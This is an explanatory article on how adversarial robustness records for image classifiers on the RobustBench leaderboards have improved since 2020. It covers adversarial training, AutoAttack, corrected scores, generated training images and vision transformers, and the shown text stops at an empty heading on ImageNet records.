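# Progress in adversarial robustness on the RobustBench leaderboards since 2020

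## What RobustBench measures and how its records have moved

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. With images, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. A network that recognises a photograph of a ship may label it a truck after every pixel has shifted by a few shades, and anyone with a copy of the network can compute these shifts quickly. A model is robust to the extent that its answers stay correct under such attacks.

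RobustBench is a public set of leaderboards, opened in 2020, that ranks image classifiers by adversarial robustness. Its main board had 99 rows in early April 2026, the date of all leaderboard figures given here. The bottom row is an ordinary network without any defence. It correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images (its clean accuracy) and 0.0% of attacked ones (its robust accuracy). The top model has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

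Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) wrote in *RobustBench* that there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, but that it was often unclear which defences made models more robust and which only made the usual attacks fail. They created the benchmark to address this by running the same attacks on all models, using the same images.

Those images come from three standard collections. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. The test set contains 10,000 of them, so one percentage point of accuracy on the leaderboard equals 100 pictures. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet is far larger, with over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

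### What the attacker may change

A threat model defines which changes an attacker may make to an image. RobustBench assumes the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, and limits only the size of the change. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the main limit is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, so no pixel value may change by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. On ImageNet, the main limit is 4/255.

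If a pixel has a red value of 120, the attacker may set it anywhere from 112 to 128, a difference that is hard to see. A red value of 3 may rise to 11 but fall only to 0, since the result must be a valid image. This small allowance is dangerous because a CIFAR picture consists of 3,072 such values (three colours for each of 1,024 pixels), and the attacker may change all of them at once, each in whichever direction does most harm.

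A second CIFAR-10 board limits the ℓ2 norm of the attacker's changes, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, to 0.5 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Within this limit, an attacker could change one value by about 127 steps or every value by about 2.3. Changing every value by the full 8 steps allowed on the first board would give a norm of about 1.7, more than three times the limit, so scores on the two boards are not comparable.

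The limits come from earlier papers and were meant to keep a picture's true label the same. Croce and colleagues concede that resisting such small changes is necessary but far from sufficient for robustness, and that a good score does not make a model safe to deploy.

Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, and the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. RobustBench therefore reports an upper bound, which is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after the attacks tried so far. A stronger attack might find harmful changes that these missed, so further testing can only lower a given model's figure.

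### Adversarial training

Nearly all the strong entries descend from one idea, adversarial training: attack the training images while the model is learning, and make it learn from the attacked versions. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big(\max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big)$$

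Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image and y for its correct label, both drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, and 𝔼 for the average over such draws. The change δ must come from 𝒮, the set of changes the threat model allows. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep the average loss low even under those changes.

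The inner problem has no exact solution in practice, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The attacked image after t steps is xᵗ. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss, and sgn keeps only its sign, so every value moves up or down by the same step size α. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has left the allowed range. With a step of 2/255, the red value of 120 might go to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step to 130 would exceed the limit, so the projection returns it to 128. Training on such images is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

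To test whether PGD is a good enough approximation, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a model trained to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. This has held up rather well for their own CIFAR-10 model, whose reported robust accuracy of 47.04% has fallen to 44.04%, and no accepted attack has pushed it lower.

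The best-known variant is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived by splitting the errors under attack into two parts. Some images the model gets wrong even without an attack. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to the boundary between two classes that an allowed change carries them across. The TRADES loss has one term for each:

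$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big(\mathcal{L}(f(x),\,y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'\in \mathbb{B}(x,\epsilon)}\mathcal{L}(f(x),\,f(x'))\Big)$$

The model f turns an image into a list of class probabilities, 𝓛 is again a loss such as cross-entropy, and 𝔹(x, ε) is the set of all images within distance ε of x. The first term rewards correct answers on the clean image. The second term penalises any difference between the predictions on the clean image and on its worst neighbour x′. Because the second term does not contain the label y, this part of the training can also use unlabelled images.

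The constant λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues increased 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 on a small network, accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. The leaderboard lists their larger released model at 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% robust accuracy.

### AutoAttack and the rules of entry

For years, researchers used PGD to test models as well as to train them, but it was a poor test. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Multiplying a network's raw scores by a large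 constant is enough to cause this, which makes the network look robust without changing any of its decisions.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. The first, APGD-CE, runs PGD on the cross-entropy loss and adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with a step size of twice the perturbation limit and checks its progress at set points over 100 iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.

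The second attack uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. A logit is the raw score that the network gives to a class before turning scores into probabilities. In its simplest form the loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i \;-\; z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, the maximum runs over the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction alike, so the constant cancels and the trick of rescaling no longer works. AutoAttack runs a targeted version that pushes the image towards nine wrong classes in turn; on CIFAR-10 that is all of them.

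FAB, the third attack, searches for the smallest change that flips the model's decision, whereas PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed limit. Square Attack, the fourth, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and relies only on the model's output scores. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images on which the earlier ones failed, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

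The variety of attacks matters because a single attack can fail badly. Croce and Hein found that one model by Pang and colleagues still classified 89.48% of the images correctly under APGD-CE, but none under the targeted DLR attack. Across 49 models from recent papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten points for 13 of them. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from an attack with 180 restarts.

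A fixed set of attacks still misses some weaknesses, so RobustBench excludes the kinds of defence most likely to exploit those gaps. It excludes models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, as happens when a defence rounds its input to a few coarse levels, because three of the four attacks rely on gradients. It also excludes models that use randomness, which makes the gradients noisy and makes robust accuracy harder to define, since the same image may get different answers on different runs. Finally, it excludes models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, because computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely computationally intensive.

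RobustBench acknowledges in its summary of these rules that some defences of the excluded kinds do help, namely those with a provable guarantee. Croce and colleagues accept that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard and say they will lift them once a reliable standard test exists for the excluded kinds. Given how many published defences had failed when re-tested, a narrower leaderboard with trustworthy numbers seems the better choice.

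### Two corrected scores

AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness even of models that RobustBench admits. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence. Its "best known robust accuracy" column gives the lowest accuracy that any accepted attack has produced, and the leaderboard ranks models by this figure. For most entries it equals the AutoAttack score or differs by a few hundredths of a point, but in two cases the difference is large enough to matter.

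MeanSparse, a method from June 2024, adds an operator to a trained network that suppresses small variations of its internal features around their mean. The MeanSparse paper applied it to the first-place model, a WideResNet-94-16 (a convolutional network 94 layers deep and 16 times the base width), which then scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. That score would be the record. But the operator also flattens the gradient around the mean. An attacker can avoid this by replacing the operator with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. With that change, the two APGD attacks lowered the score to 73.10%, below the 73.71% the model scores without MeanSparse. The apparent gain of 1.57 points became a loss of 0.61, and the same reversal occurred on the two other networks with MeanSparse on the CIFAR boards.

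*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) adds a block to an existing network. The block treats the image's features as the starting point of a differential equation, and training shapes the equation so that the features start near a stable equilibrium. A small change to the features should then die away before they reach the final layer, much as a marble nudged from the bottom of a bowl rolls back. The leaderboard entry added this block to a network that scores 66.56% by itself, and the combination scored 71.28% under AutoAttack.

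A transfer attack corrected the score by computing the harmful changes on the original network, without the added block, and feeding the altered images to the full model. This brought the score to 64.20%, again below the original network's. The block had done more to hide the gradient than to remove the weakness. In one of Kang and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 tests, accuracy under PGD had fallen from 55.59% to 34% when the attack came from a different network, and they named masked gradients as a possible reason.

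When they added the block to a TRADES model, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, fooled it on more images than any of the gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues treat that pattern as a warning sign, and AutoAttack prints an alert when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond the other three. The board marks the AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable for the Neural ODE entry but not for MeanSparse, so the alert does not catch everything. A new record that rests on AutoAttack alone therefore deserves some caution if the model contains an unusual component.

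### The records

In the corrected CIFAR-10 record under the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the main advances after Mądry's group came first from Yair Carmon and colleagues, then from two DeepMind teams led by Sven Gowal and Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi, and then from groups led by Zekai Wang, ShengYun Peng and Brian Bartoldson. The dates are those on the board, and robust accuracy is the best known figure.

| Entry | Date | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
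|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues | October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | March 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Peng and colleagues | 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The table leaves out a few intermediate leaders, among them TRADES and a 2020 method called adversarial weight perturbation, which reached 60.04%. The record has risen very unevenly, and more than half of the total gain of almost 30 points came before the leaderboard existed. The record then rose by more than six points between Carmon's entry and Gowal's, barely rose in early 2021, and did not change again until 2023. Peng's entry beat Wang's by 38 test images.

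CIFAR-100 is harder than CIFAR-10 because it has a tenth as many training images per class. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 28.42% for a model from 2019, 36.88% for Gowal and colleagues in October 2020, and 42.66% for Wang and colleagues in 2023, which is still the best. AutoAttack had measured this last figure at 42.67%, but a newer attack called MALT fooled the model on one more of the 10,000 test images.

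Several of these records depend on external images, which are real training pictures from outside the benchmark's own training set. Because these images give a clear advantage, RobustBench marks their use in an "extra data" column, and models trained without them have a separate record. By the summer of 2020 that record was 56.17%, set by adversarial weight perturbation. Gowal and colleagues raised it to 57.14% in October, almost nine points behind their own model with external images. Rebuffi and colleagues then scored 64.20% in March 2021 on a WideResNet-70-16, and 64.58% on a deeper network. Later that year a second paper from Gowal's group reached 66.10%, within half a point of the overall record. No model with external images has beaten Wang's 70.69% from 2023, so since then the overall record has also been the record without them.

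That convergence depends on what the leaderboard counts as extra data, which excludes images produced by a generative model. For example, the entry from Bartoldson and colleagues is marked "no" in the "extra data" column, although according to its note it used 300 million synthetic training images, 6,000 times as many as in CIFAR-10's training set.

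## Extra and generated training images

Long adversarial training can make an image classifier less robust on test images, whereas the test accuracy of an ordinary classifier tends to keep improving. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry's group and tracked robust accuracy on the test images throughout training. Under a PGD attack, it reached 56.8% shortly after epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), when the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, first drops. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, although the loss on attacked training images was still shrinking, a pattern they named robust overfitting. On ImageNet, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

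The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the point in training when robust accuracy peaked. With it, plain PGD training matched the published result of TRADES. Rice and colleagues also tried penalizing large weights, altering the training images in several ways, and adding new images. Only adding new images clearly beat early stopping alone.

### Why robust models need more images

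*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy problem from earlier work by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues to show why more images might help. Each input is a list of d numbers, and its label y is either +1 or −1. The input equals y times a fixed vector μ, plus a lot of random noise. A simple classifier estimates μ by multiplying each training input by its label and averaging the results. It then labels a new input +1 if it points broadly the same way as the estimate, and −1 if it points the opposite way.

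Suppose n₀ examples are enough for a useful clean accuracy. If an attacker may shift every coordinate by ε, the number needed for a useful robust accuracy is roughly

$$n \approx n_0\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

With ε = 0.1 and 100 million times as many coordinates as examples, that is 100 times n₀. The difference comes from small errors in the estimate of μ. On a clean input, the errors in different coordinates mostly cancel. The attacker shifts each coordinate against the sign of its estimated weight, so the damage is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, where the errors add up instead of cancelling. Only more examples reduce these errors. Schmidt's theorem rules out any learning method that needs far fewer than 100 times n₀.

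Carmon and colleagues proved that the additional examples don't need labels. A classifier trained on the n₀ labelled examples can predict labels for the rest, and training the final classifier with these predicted labels takes only a constant factor more inputs than with true labels.

### Pseudo-labelled images

CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, so the rest of that collection was an obvious source of extra training images. Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to select 500,000 images from it that resembled the ten CIFAR-10 classes. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 gave each image a pseudo-label, its best guess at the class. They then trained a new network on CIFAR-10 and the pseudo-labelled images with the TRADES loss. Its robust accuracy was 62.5% under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 55.4% for the original TRADES model. The new network's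 figure fell to 59.53% when it was later tested with AutoAttack. When they used the same images without adversarial training, clean accuracy was 96.4% and robust accuracy was 0%.

They also tested how much the labels matter on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with 73,000 training images and 531,000 extra labelled images. Adding the extra images without their labels raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), which appeared at the same time, found that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that labelled ones did. This makes sense, since the part of the TRADES loss that rewards stable predictions needs no labels.

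### Which training choices matter

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained more than 150 models to find which choices improve robustness. Their baseline, a WideResNet-28-10 with plain adversarial training, scored 50.80% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 58.41% with Carmon's 500,000 images added. These figures varied by about a quarter of a point over ten runs, so smaller differences mean little. The table gives the gain in points from changing one thing at a time.

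| Change | CIFAR-10 only | With external images |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES loss | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| Weight averaging | +1.41 | +0.73 |
| SiLU activations | +0.80 | +1.13 |
| Training against a limit of 9.6/255 | +1.01 | +0.36 |
| 3:7 ratio of labelled to unlabelled images | – | +0.95 |

The first row contradicts Rice and colleagues, who had found no advantage for TRADES under a weaker attack.

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and updates it after every training step:

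$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With τ = 0.995, the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the current weights θ at each step, so it mostly reflects the last few hundred steps. The copy serves as the finished model. Its performance stays near its peak for about 25 epochs, so early stopping is less likely to miss the best checkpoint.

An activation function is the curve that each unit of a network applies to its input. The usual one, ReLU, has a sharp corner at zero, while SiLU is smooth. Other smooth functions did not reliably help, so smoothness alone cannot explain the gain from SiLU.

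Larger networks were more robust, and depth helped more than width. A WideResNet-46-15 took about as long to train as a WideResNet-28-20 but scored 0.96 points higher without external images and 0.66 higher with them.

Adding more external images did not always help. Gowal and colleagues rebuilt Carmon's set with a different classifier, keeping the images it classified most confidently. Robust accuracy was 57.29% with 200,000 of these images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. The drop is within the noise, but the second half-million images did not help, probably because fewer of them belonged to any of the ten classes. The choice of images also mattered, since the rebuilt set of 500,000 gave robust accuracy 0.71 points higher than Carmon's.

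Finally, they combined TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU and the 3:7 ratio in a WideResNet-70-16. Under AutoAttack it scored 57.20% without external images and 65.88% with them. The same recipe on a WideResNet-28-10 scores 62.80% on RobustBench, so about half of the lead over Carmon's model came from the larger network. Adding the four separate gains to the 58.41% baseline gives 62.26%, close to the smaller network's score, so no single change accounts for the record.

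### CutMix and weight averaging

That left models trained without external images far behind. The usual way to enlarge a small training set is data augmentation, which makes altered copies of its images. CutMix, for example, pastes a patch of one image into another. Three earlier groups, including Gowal's, had found that augmentation beyond simple shifts and flips did not help adversarial training.

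*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) found that CutMix helps, but only when combined with weight averaging. Without averaging, CutMix reaches about the same peak robust accuracy as simple shifts, but it prevents robust overfitting, so accuracy stays level after the peak instead of falling. Weight averaging can then combine many equally good versions of the network. With simple shifts, the later versions are worse and make the averaged network less accurate.

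The same team examined this more closely in a second paper, *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021). They compared three snapshots that came from one CutMix run and had nearly equal robust accuracy. Of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot got an average of 888 wrong that the other two got right. Averaging the snapshots' predictions would therefore correct many errors, and averaging their weights has a similar effect because adversarially trained networks are close to linear over small changes. With both CutMix and weight averaging, the WideResNet-70-16's robust accuracy rose from 57.14% to 60.07%.

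CutMix was less useful when external images were available. It lowered the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from 63.05% to 62.06%, but raised that of a WideResNet-70-16 from 65.88% to 66.56%, which was the record in March 2021.

### Images from a generator

By then 80 Million Tiny Images had been withdrawn because it contained offensive pictures. Rebuffi and colleagues replaced the external images with the output of generative models trained only on CIFAR-10's own training set. The best was a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), which learns to remove noise from images in small steps and can then produce a new picture from pure noise. A million DDPM images raised the WideResNet-70-16's robust accuracy from 57.14% to 63.58%, and adding CutMix brought it to 64.20%.

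To test whether added images bring real variety, they took 10,000 from each source and used a measure of visual similarity to find each image's nearest neighbour among the CIFAR-10 training set, the test set and the rest of the sample. Good new images should be as close to test images as to training images, and should not mostly resemble each other. BigGAN and VDVAE in the table are older kinds of generator. The last column gives the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 trained with images from each source, compared with 54.44% without added images.

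| Source | Nearest in training set | Nearest in test set | Nearest in own sample | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 84.04% | 4.45% | 11.51% | 57.50% |
| VDVAE | 6.71% | 5.76% | 87.53% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 11.53% | 10.51% | 77.96% | 55.99% |
| DDPM | 21.79% | 20.16% | 58.05% | 60.73% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 30.12% | 29.20% | 40.68% | 63.05% |

Among the four sources of new images, robust accuracy rises as the images spread more evenly. CutMix does not fit this pattern, because its images stay close to the training set but still lead to higher robust accuracy than those from two of the generators.

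*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation for why a generator helps even when its only source is the same 50,000 images. An ordinary classifier trained on those images is already about 96% accurate, so good labels are available. But adversarial training also needs more varied realistic images around which to make the classifier's answers stable, and a generator can supply them.

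They proved that for a network of unlimited capacity, three conditions are sufficient for generated images to work as well as real ones. The classifier that provides the labels must be right on all realistic images. The generator must not produce adversarial examples for that classifier, since these would get wrong labels. The generator must also have some chance of producing an image near any realistic one, though it need not produce different kinds of images in the right proportions. A network of limited capacity needs a generator closer to the real distribution. The proof does not establish how much generated images help in practice.

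Results from even a very crude generator gave some support to this account. For each class, Gowal and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the pixel values of the 5,000 training images and drew 100,000 samples, which looked like coloured blurs. Robust accuracy rose by 0.93 points when these samples made up a fifth of each training batch, but fell when they made up more than half. Poor labels did less harm than one might expect. A WideResNet-70-16 still scored 59.83% with DDPM images labelled by a classifier that was only 74.47% accurate.

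With 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs of training, the same network reached 66.10%. A much smaller ResNet-18 reached 58.50%, more than the WideResNet-70-16 scored without generated images. On ImageNet, five million generated images helped little, raising a ResNet-152 from 44.44% to 45.30% and a ResNet-50 by 0.18 points.

### A better generator

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept nearly the same training method but replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model. EDM's images are closer to real ones by the usual measure, Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. EDM's best setting has an FID of 1.82, compared with 3.28 for the DDPM images. EDM can also generate images of a requested class, so the labels don't have to be guessed.

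Wang and colleagues produced sets of a million images of different quality by varying the number of denoising steps, and trained a WideResNet-28-10 on each. Five steps gave an FID of 35.54 and robust accuracy of 57.78%, ten gave 2.48 and 62.81%, and twenty gave 1.82 and 63.35%. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding plainly bad images.

A better FID does not always bring higher robust accuracy. Images generated without a specified class had an FID of 1.96 at best but gave a robust accuracy of 62.45%, less than the ten-step images, whose FID was worse. Gowal and colleagues found a larger mismatch in 2021, when StyleGAN2 images had a better FID than DDPM images (2.57 against 3.15) but gave a robust accuracy of 58.17% instead of 60.73%. The StyleGAN2 images were slightly closer to the training set than to the test set, a sign that the generator had partly memorised its training images.

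Another experiment varied the number of images and kept training at 400 epochs. Each epoch used 50,000 images, 35,000 of them generated, so a larger set did not lengthen training.

| Generated images | Robust accuracy at best checkpoint | At end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
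| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting disappears at about 500,000 images, and beyond a million the gains are small. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity. Another reason is that 400 epochs use only 14 million generated images, so most of the 50 million are never used. The gain from one to five million may also understate the value of quantity, because the million images were the fifth of a larger pool that a classifier had labelled most confidently, while the larger sets were unfiltered. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), which reused Wang's images to train models with provable guarantees, selected its million at random to avoid this bias.

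Large sets of generated images help when training is long. With 20 million images, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the WideResNet-28-10's robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered it from 54.57% to 53.13%, even with early stopping. The record run trained a WideResNet-70-16 on 50 million images for 2,000 epochs, which would take about two weeks on eight A100 GPUs at the reported speed. It reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy, compared with 88.74% clean accuracy for the model trained with 100 million DDPM images.

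### Quality, quantity, training time and network size

Four results on the same network, a WideResNet-70-16 without external images, divide up the gain between 2020 and 2023.

| Generated images | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.14% | – |
| 1 million from DDPM | 63.58% | +6.44 |
| 100 million from DDPM, with longer training | 66.10% | +2.52 |
| 50 million from EDM, 2,000 epochs as before | 70.69% | +4.59 |

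The first million generated images added nearly half of the total 13.55 points. The last step comes closest to isolating image quality, since it used half as many images, the same number of epochs and the same batch size. But Wang's method also differed in other ways. On the smaller network, requesting a class for each image added 0.90 points. Label smoothing, which trains the model to give the correct class slightly less than full probability, added 0.52, although Gowal's group had found no benefit from it in 2020. If both effects carry over to the larger network, a little over three points are left to attribute to image quality.

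The second step combines more images with longer training. In Wang's experiments on the smaller network, longer training added 3.62 points, while going from one million to 50 million images at a fixed training length added 1.18, which suggests that training time matters more. The two effects are hard to separate, though, because long training helps only when there are enough images to prevent robust overfitting.

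Using a larger network adds to these gains. With one million EDM images and 400 epochs, the WideResNet-70-16 beat the WideResNet-28-10 by 2.19 points. With 50 million images, the lead was 3.52 points, although the larger network trained for 2,000 epochs and the smaller one for 1,600.

The better generator made an even larger difference on CIFAR-100, where it lowered the FID from 5.58 to 2.09. The best earlier model with generated images had scored 34.64%. Wang and colleagues reached 38.69% with the same network, the same number of images and half as many epochs, and 42.67% with 50 million images and 2,000 epochs.

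## Larger and different networks, on CIFAR and ImageNet

Several groups have entered two sizes of the same network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which gives an idea of how much size alone affects robust accuracy. The smaller is a WideResNet-28-10 with 36 million weights, and the larger is a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million. The table gives the robust accuracy of five such pairs.

| Entry | Added images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | Gain in points |
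|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | External | 62.76% | 65.87% | +3.11 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 1 million generated | 60.73% | 64.20% | +3.47 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | 63.38% | 66.10% | +2.72 |
| Pang and colleagues, 2022 | 1 million generated | 61.04% | 63.35% | +2.31 |
| Zekai Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 20 or 50 million generated | 67.31% | 70.69% | +3.38 |

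Having more than seven times as many weights therefore raises robust accuracy by about three points. When Rebuffi's group deepened the larger network from 70 layers to 106, robust accuracy rose by only another 0.38 points.

The two networks in the last pair also differ in how they were trained. The smaller one had fewer generated images, and its batches were twice as large, so it made about 40% fewer weight updates despite training for more epochs. On CIFAR-100, both sizes trained on the same 50 million images and the larger still led by 3.89 points, so the number of images is probably not the main reason for the gap in the last pair.

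### Design rules for convolutional networks

Researchers can also redesign the network without enlarging it. In *Robust Principles* (2023), Peng and colleagues proposed three rules for convolutional networks. The first is to keep the ratio of width to depth within a certain range. The second is to begin with ordinary overlapping convolutions instead of cutting the image into separate patches. The third is to use a smooth activation function and a squeeze-and-excitation step in the network's repeated blocks. This step averages each feature channel over the whole image and uses the averages to set how strongly to scale each channel.

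Applying these rules to the WideResNet-70-16 gave 71.07%, 0.38 points more than Wang's model. The comparison is fair because both models used the same number of generated images, training length and batch size. But the gain is only slightly larger than the difference between Gowal's repeated runs, which was a quarter of a point. A WideResNet already begins with a convolution, and Wang's version already had a smooth activation, so there was little for the rules to change.

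### Vision transformers on CIFAR

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. It then uses attention to combine information from all the patches, whereas a convolution combines only neighbouring pixels. For a long time, transformers did poorly on the CIFAR boards. The best one listed for CIFAR-10, an XCiT-L12 from 2022, has a robust accuracy of 57.58%, barely more than Gowal's WideResNet-70-16 reached without added images.

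Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) argued in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* that transformers had lagged on CIFAR because they can fit intricate patterns and so overfit a small training set. Transformers already led on ImageNet, which has far more images. Wu and colleagues therefore used the TRADES loss to train standard ViTs on the 50 million CIFAR-10 images that Wang's group had generated.

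Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images used to train a ViT-B/2, a network with 85 million weights and patches two pixels wide. After 1,000 epochs, robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack (not AutoAttack) was 56.85% with real images only, 71.29% with half generated images, 73.52% with 80% and 73.77% with 90%. Clean accuracy rose from 77.16% to 94.40%. They point out that the best share for WideResNets is 80%, and take the ViT's higher best share as further evidence that it needs a lot of data. The difference between 80% and 90% is too small to support this, but the jump from none to half supports their main argument. Leaving out the real images lowered accuracy by only 0.21 points.

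The change of optimiser mattered too. Researchers usually train WideResNets with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Wu and colleagues used Lion, which keeps only the sign of a running average of gradients, so every weight moves by the same amount. The ViT-B/2 reached a clean accuracy of 94.35% with Lion and 75.06% with SGD. The team took the SGD learning rate from Wang's WideResNet recipe, so a better-tuned rate might have narrowed the gap. They also tested whether Lion alone explained the ViT's results, and found that switching a WideResNet-28-10 to Lion raised its score only from 67.31% to 67.42%.

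Some settings also had to change. In TRADES, the weight on stable predictions (1/λ) works best at 5 for WideResNets. For the ViT-B/2, lowering it from 5 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 93.39% to 94.35% and robust accuracy from 70.98% to 71.31%. The next table compares the finished models with Wang's under AutoAttack.

| Network | Weights | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
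| WideResNet-70-16 (Wang) | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

At equal training length, the ViT-L/2 leads Wang's WideResNet by 1.48 points. Training the ViT five times as long, for 10,000 epochs, adds another 2.80 points, but nobody has trained the WideResNet that long on the same images. The closest comparison is Bartoldson's WideResNet-94-16, which according to Wu and colleagues also trained for 10,000 epochs, on more and better generated images, and scored 73.71%. The ViT beat it with fewer and worse images, which is good evidence for the transformer. Running the smaller ViT-B/2 takes 21.85 billion operations per image, compared with 38.81 billion for the WideResNet-70-16.

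The transformers also did well in the other CIFAR tests. A ViT-L/2 reached 44.07% on CIFAR-100, compared with the leaderboard's 42.66%, and 86.06% on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 limit, compared with 84.97%.

The 74.97% (74.94% in another of the paper's tables) is 1.26 points above the top CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench, but the leaderboard did not list the model in April 2026. The figure comes from the researchers' own AutoAttack run. There is less reason to doubt it than the MeanSparse or Neural ODE results, because a standard ViT has no unusual component that would hide gradients.

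### The ImageNet records

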